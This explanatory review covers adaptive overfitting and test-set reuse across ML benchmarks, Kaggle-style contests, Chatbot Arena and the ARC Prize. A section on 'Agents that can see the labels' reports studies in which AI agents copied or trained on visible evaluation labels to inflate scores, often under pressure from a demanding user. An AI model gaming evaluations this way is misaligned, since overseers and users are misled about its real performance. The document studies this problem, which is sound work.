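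The 9 to 13 points overstate the overfitting, because choosing the model with the best test score also selects for luck on the test set. If an agent had built 100 equally good models with independent errors, the best test score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which alone could win a medal in a close contest. The levelling-off is better evidence of overfitting because no test score influenced it.

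Several of the same researchers later looked for the cause. In the earlier experiments, each candidate program had computed its own validation score, often on its own random split of the data, so a high score could come from a lucky split or a bug in the scoring code as well as from adaptation to the validation examples. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a bug that produced perfect validation scores on any data and ruined the rest of the search. Their new system split the labelled data once for each contest. The agent trained on 80%, scores on another 10% guided its search, and the last 10% served only to choose the final solution. The agent never saw the labels for either 10%, and a separate program computed all the scores.

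Across 30 contests, the agents' average percentile rank among human entries was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours with the old scoring method. With the new rules, it was 71.8 and 76.0. The team also tested directly for adaptive overfitting. If the search had overfitted to the 10% that guided it, choosing the final solution on that part should have given clearly worse test results than choosing on the untouched 10%, but the difference was marginal. Choosing by the test score itself would have added only about four percentile points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy scoring caused the earlier decline, but say real overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

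A fixed split removes much of this noise because similar models tend to get the same examples right and wrong. If two models each have a true accuracy of 80% and disagree on 5% of examples, chance typically separates their scores by 0.7 points on one shared set of 1,000 validation examples, and by 1.8 points on two separate sets of that size. A search that compares hundreds of candidates on different splits will therefore often pick a model that scored highest only because its split happened to be easier.

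Selection by test score also affects comparisons between developers' results. In 2024 the best agent won medals in 16.9% of the MLE-bench contests. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, report medal rates of 80.0% for Sapient Intelligence's PRAXIST and 73.3% for Anthropic's Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each contest, they report PRAXIST's highest-scoring official attempt that passed an integrity check, so the test score helped to choose the result. In Toledo's experiments, which used older agents and easier contests, choosing by test score added more to the medal rate than PRAXIST's lead of 6.7 points.

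### Models with short descriptions

Hundreds of queries may do little damage because successful models are simple to describe. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, developed this idea to explain why ImageNet had survived years of reuse. If k bits are enough to describe a model, it is one of about 2^k possible models, so the 95% margin is the same as for k yes-or-no answers from a leaderboard:

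margin = sqrt((k ln 2 + ln 40) / (2n))

Here k depends only on the length of the final description. A researcher could query the test set a million times without widening the margin, as long as her final model had a short description.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a description. A large neural network has millions of parameters, and writing them all out would take far more bits than there are test labels. Arora and Zhang instead count the instructions an expert would need to train an equally good network from the public training data. The expert must know everything known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since, like Rip van Winkle after his twenty-year sleep. The instruction "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough for this expert, because momentum is older than ImageNet. Batch normalisation came later and may have become popular because it raised ImageNet scores,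 so the description must include a full explanation of it.

Arora and Zhang describe ResNet-152, a network from 2015, in 426 bits, if the expert already knows AlexNet, the 2012 network whose design may not have depended on the contest's images. ResNet-152's top five guesses missed the right class for 4.49% of the 50,000 validation images. A version of the bound that is tighter for low error rates puts its true error rate at no more than 7.39%. If the expert doesn't know AlexNet and English takes more bits to encode, the description grows to 1,032 bits and the limit rises to 9.49%.

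These limits are much more useful than the margin of about 28 points that comes from counting 700 exact scores on a test set of this size. They still allow the true error to be about twice the reported one, and they depend on a large test set. With 4,000 labels, the simple formula gives a margin of 19 points for 426 bits. Arora and Zhang also had to write the descriptions and count the bits themselves, because no one can test whether an expert who knows nothing of the work done since 2012 could follow them.

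### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

Researchers can run that test with agents. Martin Bertran, Aaron Roth (who co-invented the reusable holdout) and Steven Wu did so in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, published in June 2026. They used separate instances of Claude Opus for three jobs. An explorer wrote and revised a training program for up to several hundred rounds, receiving only a validation score for each model. Whenever it set a new best score, a compressor read its notes and summarised the strategy in at most 64 tokens (short words or parts of words), or 32 in a stricter version. A reproducer then had to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data, without the validation data or any of the explorer's code.

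A summary for a language-modelling task begins "12L 768 6h128 rope", meaning that the reproducer should use 12 layers of width 768, six attention heads of size 128 and a particular way of encoding word positions. An expert can follow this summary, and it contains no information about individual validation examples.

The team used eight tasks, including image recognition on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, sentiment analysis, income prediction from census data, and a task with synthetic gene-expression data. The explorers set 41 new best scores, which the paper calls checkpoints. The reproducers matched 38 of them with both 64-token and 32-token summaries. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. On the language-modelling task, the team tried even shorter summaries. Performance held at 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when the batch size and some details of the network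 no longer fit in the summary.

A reproducer counted as matching if its score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. This standard is loose enough that a few points of overfitting could go unnoticed, since at 94% accuracy it allows a shortfall of 4.7 points. On the sentiment task, reproducers given a blank summary reached 91.1% accuracy, which is within 5% of the explorer's best result of about 94%. A blank summary was also enough to pass the census task. The gene-expression task is more informative, because a blank summary gave about 62% and the best models reached about 75%. Reproducers matched all four checkpoints on that task from 32 tokens.

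The formal guarantee is also weak. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary can hold about 530 bits, and with 5,000 validation examples the margin is almost 20 points. In principle, 530 bits could record which of 530 random lists had scored above chance, which is all the information the boosting attack requires. The summaries contained ordinary design choices, so they probably held much less information about the validation set, but Bertran and colleagues leave open how to measure it. Their guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, so the explorer's model could still have overfitted, although its validation scores stayed close to its scores on separate holdout data in all eight tasks.

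### One bit per query

In a second experiment, the team gave the explorer one bit of feedback per model instead of a score. The bit showed whether the model had beaten the explorer's previous best. The original Ladder also reports only improvements, but gives a rounded score for each. On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout data as those with full scores, or slightly better.

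Here the guarantee covers the explorer's own models. The team fixed two limits in advance: a run ended after 50 queries or seven improvements, whichever came first. The first model always counts as an improvement. By the seventh improvement, the only thing the explorer has learned from the validation set is which six of the other 49 queries were improvements. There are 13,983,816 possibilities, and the union bound covers them all. If N is the number of possibilities and the 5% risk of error is divided equally among the seven improvements, then

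margin = sqrt(ln(2 × N × 7 / 0.05) / (2n))

For n = 5,000 validation examples, this gives:

| Improvements so far | Possible feedback (N) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

For comparison, the margin would be 2.8 points for 50 models fixed in advance, and about 6 points without a limit on improvements. The limit matters more in a longer contest. With 700 submissions, 4,000 labels and at most seven improvements, the margin under the same formula is 6.9 points, compared with 21.9 for the original Ladder. The limit would also stop the attacker who corrects two answers at a time, because she would run out of improvements after fixing about a dozen labels. But an honest team might use up its seven improvements on small early gains, and the guarantee no longer holds if the organiser then raises the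 limit.

The margin can be even narrower for very accurate models, whose scores vary less by chance. For CIFAR-10, where the final accuracy was about 94%, it falls from 4.7 points to 2.5. The observed difference between validation and holdout accuracy on the five classification tasks ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points. In several cases the intervals around early and late models did not overlap, which shows at 95% confidence that the agent had made real progress.

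This is the closest thing to a direct test of Blum and Hardt's suggestion that analysts protect themselves by following only their clear improvements. It shows that an agent can work just as well without the other information, but not that an agent ignores the exact scores when it has them. A human competitor who wants to combine 800 models by regression does need the exact scores.

### What the agent already knew

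Both experiments assume that the agent could learn about the validation examples only through the summary or the one-bit answers. Bertran and colleagues point out that Claude may have memorised some of the examples during training, since most of the datasets are public. They give two reasons to doubt that this had much effect: the explorers needed many rounds to reach their best models, and the reproducers did worse when the summaries became very short. For ImageNet, they also barred the agents from using pretrained networks, which might have learned from the validation images. They accept that this evidence is not conclusive and suggest repeating the experiments on data collected after the language model's training.

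Claude could also have an advantage without remembering any images. It has presumably read years of papers reporting which designs score well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the team made its validation and holdout sets by dividing those benchmarks' evaluation images in half. Arora and Zhang exclude this kind of knowledge by requiring that their expert know nothing discovered since the test set was created. A description that is short for Claude might therefore be long for that expert. The holdout images can't reveal the problem, because the published scores were based on both halves. The synthetic gene-expression data don't have this problem, which is another reason to give that task more weight than the others.

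### Agents that can see the labels

An agent that receives only scores learns about the validation set slowly. If it can open the file of labels, it can train on the validation examples or copy the labels into its predictions, and limiting its queries won't prevent this. A file of 5,000 yes-or-no labels holds up to 5,000 bits, while 50 queries that each return one bit reveal at most 50. Both methods can produce a high public score that is a poor guide to performance on new data, but an organiser can prevent the second by storing the labels where the agent can't read them.

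To check whether their rebuilding test would fail for overfitted models, Bertran, Roth and Wu let explorers read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. They also made some tasks easier to overfit, for example by cutting the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and making some labels wrong. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the holdout score, in relative terms. The explorers had usually trained these on the validation examples. Reproducers given 128-token summaries failed to match any of the 38, and also failed to match 6 of the other 64.

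The test therefore detected every case of severe overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. But these cases were easy to detect, because a reproducer without the validation examples can't train on them. It is still unknown whether the test would detect a gap of two or three points that an agent had built up from scores alone, because the score-only runs produced no such gap.

Agents will also use visible labels when nobody has told them they must. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, gave 13 agents 34 tasks based mostly on Kaggle contests. The agent's working folder contained the public evaluation file with its labels, while a separate private set was hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agent used the public labels as a shortcut in at least one round. (The paper's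 conclusion gives 462, but its rates for individual model families fit 403 better.) This happened in all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 agents.

OpenAI's models mostly copied the public labels into their predictions, while Anthropic's more often trained on them. On a task to find characters in old Japanese texts, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the public labels into predictions and got a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00. The agents with the best private scores also tended to take shortcuts more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. A language model classified which rounds contained shortcuts, and it agreed with the majority of human judges in 92% of a sample. Most of its errors were missed shortcuts, so the count of 403 rounds is more likely to be too low than too high.

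The wording of the instructions made a large difference, although Chen and colleagues tested each version in only 12 runs. The first shortcut came after about 20 rounds on average when the user was polite, but after about four when the user was demanding. With the standard instructions, the agent took a shortcut in all 12 runs. A reminder that the labels belonged to a held-out test set reduced this to nine, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one. A ban is easy to add, but hiding the labels is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying.

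Rule-breaking was much rarer without a demanding user, but it still distorted the top of the ranking. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a model that predicts flight delays. Each run allowed 40 experiments, scored on 100,000 labelled flights that the agent could see but was not supposed to train on. In the main part of the study, agents broke the data rules in 10 of 312 runs, either by training on those flights or by calculating features from the batch of flights they were scoring.

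These runs also did better on a million hidden flights. Those that trained on the evaluation labels had an AUC between 0.786 and 0.829, while the best run that followed the rules had 0.770. The official training data came from 2005, but the evaluation and hidden flights both came from 2006, so training on the extra labels helped the models predict flights from that year. A high score on a hidden test set can therefore be evidence that a model predicts well, but not that its maker followed the rules. If the 312 runs had been ranked by hidden score alone, rule-breakers would have taken the first seven places. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how each program used the data.

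## Language model leaderboards: several scores and unpublished trials

A Kaggle contest ranks everyone by one score, while language model leaderboards usually report several, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, and leave readers to decide which matter. Developers also test many versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Both practices weaken the argument that reusing a test set does little harm, which depends on people following only clear improvements on a single best score.

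### More criteria, more winners

Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard on which every model has one error rate per criterion. Users can ask for a ranking under any weighting of the criteria, and the organiser reports the error of the best model so far under that weighting. Competitors can use these answers to design their next model.

One of their examples has two criteria and three models, which arrive in this order:

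| Model | Error on criterion 1 | Error on criterion 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On a leaderboard that shows only the average, the second model sets a record and the third does not change it. But for a user who cares only about criterion 2, the third model takes the lead with an error of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the best earlier model. Each new model therefore changes the best result for some user, so the organiser has to report something about each one.

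Allouah and Duchi calculate a leaderboard's frontier capacity, the largest number of models that can arrive one after another with each beating all the earlier ones by a set margin under some weighting of the scores. With a single score and a margin of 0.1, the capacity is 11, because an error rate can fall by 0.1 at most ten times after the first model. The capacity grows exponentially with the number of scores, because the number of possible combinations of strengths and weaknesses does too.

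Their main result concerns the number of test examples an organiser needs for k adaptive submissions, at a fixed accuracy and confidence:

examples needed ≈ log k, if the number of criteria stays fixed as k grows

examples needed ≈ sqrt(k), if the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k

The first rate is as good as the rate for models fixed in advance. The second is the rate for answering k arbitrary adaptive questions, so reporting only the best model no longer has an advantage. Between these cases, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches sqrt(k).

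Log k is only about 7 for 700 submissions, and many language model leaderboards have that many criteria. But the theorem doesn't give a practical value for the constant that multiplies log k. Allouah and Duchi ran a simulation with 4,095 random predictors and one final vote. The smallest number of criteria they tried that let every predictor win once was 36, about four times log k, and they had designed the criteria and weightings to produce this result.

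### Turning a win into an answer

The proof that sqrt(k) examples are necessary shows how a competitor could use such a leaderboard to ask any question. Suppose she wants to know how often a list of guesses is right. If each right guess counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, the true average, μ, is 0.2 for a list with 60% accuracy.

She picks the third profile from the table and builds a model with slightly scaled-down versions of its errors, 0.855 and 0.095. She then adds 0.025 × (1 + μ) to both errors, without needing to know μ, by making the model err slightly more often where the guess is right. On criterion 2 the model's error is now between 0.095 and 0.145, while earlier models built the same way have errors of at least 0.38. Her model therefore wins under that weighting whatever μ is, and the organiser must report its error. If the reported error is 0.125, she subtracts 0.095, divides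 by 0.025, subtracts 1 and gets μ = 0.2.

For her next question, she needs a new profile that beats all the earlier ones under a different weighting, and the frontier capacity limits the number of such profiles. If the winning margin is γ and the leaderboard is accurate to within ε, her answers are accurate to within 4ε/γ. A leaderboard that scored k of these submissions accurately would therefore answer k adaptive questions, which is known to require on the order of sqrt(k) examples.

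Hiding the numbers and naming only the winner does not help much. The competitor can submit two models with the same profile, one with the unknown μ and the other with a known value such as 0. She learns from the winner which value is larger, and by repeating this with new profiles she can halve the range of possible values for μ each time. Restricting the weightings helps more. If users can rank models by only one criterion at a time, the number of criteria has to be of order k, instead of log k, before the leaderboard becomes this hard to reuse.

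The construction relies on an artificial benchmark where a competitor can build a model with any combination of scores across tasks. Real language models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, which may leave far fewer ways to win.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. A simple version would keep a new model only if it improves on the best score under the weighting that a user has just requested, so it would discard models that score best under later weightings. Suppose the organiser has kept a model with error 0 on criterion 1 and error 1 on criterion 2, and a model with the reverse errors arrives while the user is asking about criterion 1. The simple version would discard the new model, even though the next user may ask about criterion 2, where it is better.

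Their Frontier Ladder therefore keeps a set of profiles and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the new model's error on every criterion.
2. Find the weighting under which it improves most on the profiles already kept.
3. Add random noise to that improvement and compare it with a threshold. If it falls short, discard the profile.
4. Otherwise, add noise to the profile itself and keep it.
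5. Answer the user's request with the best kept profile under her weighting.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, and the frontier capacity limits how often step 4 can happen. With one criterion, the method has the same rate as the Shaky Ladder. When there are so many criteria that the limit no longer helps, the organiser does better to ignore the profiles and add noise to every answer, which takes about sqrt(k) examples.

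The guarantee has little practical use even with two criteria. For an error of two percentage points, the paper's general limit on the number of kept profiles is about four million, which is too high to constrain a contest with 700 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler method could work with test sets of realistic size.

### An attack on four benchmarks

To see whether the problem could arise on real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi attacked stored results from four: HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, which are collections of varied tasks; LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions; and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models whose weights are public. They set aside some questions for planning the attack and randomly divided the rest into a reused set, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out set twice as large.

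The attacker picks two good models that tend to fail on different questions. She builds thousands of routers, each of which sends every question to one of the two models by a random rule fixed in advance. This takes almost no work, because the stored answers already show how each model did. Finally, she combines the rules that scored well into one router by majority vote, as in the boosting attack.

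The team compared two kinds of feedback. The first showed only new records in the overall average. The second showed a router's scores on all criteria only if they were undominated, meaning that no earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The table gives the share of 250 random divisions of the data that produced a false winner, which is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

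| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | False winners, undominated profiles shown | False winners, single average shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

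None of the final routers came first on the held-out questions. On HELM Capabilities, their average rank on those questions was between fifth and sixth, whichever feedback the attacker had received.

The difference comes from how many routers the attacker learns about. On HELM Lite, the leaderboard with undominated profiles revealed almost 13,000 of the 32,765 random routers in an average trial, because with ten criteria a router can often beat each earlier submission on at least one. The leaderboard with a single average almost never revealed any on HELM Lite, and revealed about two per trial on the other three benchmarks. A vote among two routers adds little, so most of the false winners in the last column probably come from ordinary best-of-k luck, in which one router out of thousands happened to suit the reused questions.

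Requiring a minimum margin of improvement, as the Ladder does, reduces false winners but doesn't eliminate them. When Allouah and Duchi required every reported improvement on HELM Capabilities to exceed half a percentage point under some weighting, the false-winner rate fell to 66.8% with profiles and 8.4% with the average. Larger margins lowered the rate further but also began to hide real progress.

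These results come from a deliberate attack and don't show how often ordinary development goes wrong in this way. At five a day, 32,768 submissions would take almost 18 years. Developers also build new models to answer questions better, whereas the routers differed only at random. On the other hand, real leaderboards often publish every model's score on every task, which is more than the attacker received. Allouah and Duchi point out that settling the matter would require tracing which comparisons guided the design of later models and then checking the gains on fresh questions. Until that is done, the good record of ImageNet and Kaggle, where one score mattered, is weak evidence about leaderboards with several scores.

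### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses questions from visitors to its website instead of a fixed test set. Since 2023, visitors have typed in questions, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model converts these votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their direct contests, and one with a 10-point lead should win about 51%.

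Companies can also enter unreleased models under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled Arena's contests between January and March 2025 and traced 27 such variants to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. A company saw the results privately and could release the best variant without the other scores being published. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

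The dispute that followed was mostly about how much a company gains. In an early version of the study, a simulation showed a gain of around 100 points. The revised text gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten. Arena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. It ran its own simulation of identical models and found a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 after 3,000 votes each.

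The two sides were measuring different things. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good models would be about 14 points too high. The operators' 11 points could therefore plausibly come from luck alone. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and most of that variation would have to come from real differences in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the operators' side, objects to mixing luck with real differences in quality, since helping a company find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

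Singh and colleagues also ran a test on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, and the operators pointed out that the intervals overlapped. But a company that could publish either score would pick 1069 and gain four places by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

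### Why fresh votes matter

This is mainly a selection effect. On a Kaggle leaderboard, 700 submissions are all scored against the same 4,000 labels, so a competitor can carry lucky matches from one submission into the next. On Arena, each variant is scored on its own votes, on questions that people have just typed in, so its luck is independent of what the company knew when it built the variant. Even if a company redesigns its model after every result, luck inflates its best score by no more than the usual bias from picking the best of k scores.

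The error from choosing a lucky variant also shrinks after release, as new votes come in. If a variant's score was 11 points too high from luck after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes reduces the error to about 6.6 points. If the score uses only the fresh votes, this error disappears. In its reply, Arena promised that when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Under its current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), Arena marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes.

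Fresh votes do not remove an advantage that a model gains by suiting Arena's visitors. Private trials also give a company more of those visitors' questions to learn from. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions similar to Arena's and judged by a language model. Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard is a different benchmark with no human votes. This limits what the experiment can prove about Arena scores, but the mechanism is believable. A model trained this way would probably keep its lead with new visitors, so its score would be accurate for Arena but might be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

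Singh and colleagues also objected to private testing as unfair, calling it an unstated policy that benefited a few companies. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, had published rules in March 2024 that allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models, with private results and the option to withdraw. In their reply, however, the operators promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which the current policy does. This promise suggests that the earlier rules had left the point unclear.

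Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena still shares the results of unreleased models only with their makers. In its defense, it pointed out that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address companies testing dozens of models, releasing one and quietly dropping the rest. He has a point, since readers who see one score can't tell whether it was the only try or the best of 27.

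### Hidden trials on a fixed test set

The problem lasts longer on leaderboards that don't collect new votes. If a company tries 27 variants on a fixed set of questions and publishes the best score, that score stays inflated by luck. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate the largest number of hidden trials at which a published lead would still be statistically significant, since an outsider doesn't know the actual number.

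How large a lead needs to be depends on how similar the variants are, because identical variants provide no extra chances of a lucky score. In the scenarios considered, 27 related variants count as 5 to 19 independent tries. A lead then has to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a single model.

How similar two models appear depends on the score used to compare them. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation between variants was 0.90 over all questions but only 0.46 for the score that decided the ranking. That score was the unweighted average of two test scores, one from 14,042 exam questions and the other from 1,319 school mathematics problems. The mathematics test contributed about 91% of the random variation in the average, and the variants agreed much less on it. Using 0.90 would make the threshold for a statistically significant lead too low.

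Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant even if its maker had tried only one model, so hidden trials made no difference to those results. Moving up one place is therefore usually no evidence that a model is better. The leaderboard may still separate good models from bad ones, since neighbours on a crowded list are bound to be close. The third-placed model's lead was one of the three that were significant, but it would not be if the company had tried three or more variants.

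The method assumes that the company chose from a fixed list of variants. The calculation does not apply if the company used test scores to design new variants, as Kaggle competitors can do with a public leaderboard.

### The ARC Prize's 100 private tasks

The ARC Prize, a contest of visual puzzles, had that problem even though its test set was private. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The private set had 100 puzzles and had not changed since 2019. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes how competitors never saw these puzzles, but Kaggle scored their entries on the same 100. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024.

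ARC Prize (2024) warned of "some risk of overfitting" when it announced the 2024 winners, because competitors had made on the order of 10,000 attempts on the test set. The total was probably higher, since teams submitted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, though some of those may not have received a score.

With 100 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 13.6 percentage points even for a single solver fixed in advance, and 25 points for 10,000 such solvers. When solvers are designed from earlier scores, counting the possible transcripts of answers gives no useful guarantee after about 280 answers, even if each answer is only a yes or a no.

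The puzzles are harder to attack than yes-or-no labels because a random grid is almost never right, so a vote among random guesses would achieve nothing. But a competitor with several decent solvers could, like the routers, vary which solver handles which puzzles and use the score to learn which combination works best on these 100. The score would rise even though none of the solvers had improved. Less deliberate tuning could have a similar effect over five years.

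Nobody has measured how much of this happened. A second leaderboard in 2024, for systems that could call commercial language models, used different hidden puzzles. Its best system scored 53.6%, and the contest winner scored 53.5%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the systems differed and the organisers suspected that the two puzzle sets differed in difficulty.

A test set is private in the statistical sense if nobody uses its scores to design an entry. The ARC puzzles were secret, but each team saw its result and could try again, so the same 100 tasks served as a public leaderboard and also decided the prizes.

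For the next contest, the organisers used a new and harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, with 120 "semi-private" puzzles for the leaderboard and a separate 120 private ones for the final scores (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the winner scored 24% on the private puzzles. That is far below the previous year's 55.5%, but the drop isn't evidence of earlier overfitting because the new puzzles were harder.

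The new private set protects the final ranking from tuning, but it is still small. For a solver that gets 24% of 120 puzzles right, the standard error is almost 4 percentage points. The fourth and fifth teams scored 6.67% and 6.53%, a difference of less than a fifth of one puzzle, which is too small to show which team's solver is better.

Testing a commercial model on the semi-private puzzles also exposes them to the company that runs it. ARC Prize's published testing policy relies on agreements that companies will not keep the data, and on a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. The organisers also compare scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. They normally expect higher scores on the public ones, which developers can study, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private set is becoming less reliable too. The policy restricts the private set to a few trusted parties.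 Chollet and colleagues planned to run the ARC-AGI-2 contest again in 2026, and if the same 120 private puzzles decide it, entrants will already have had one round of feedback from the final scores of 2025.
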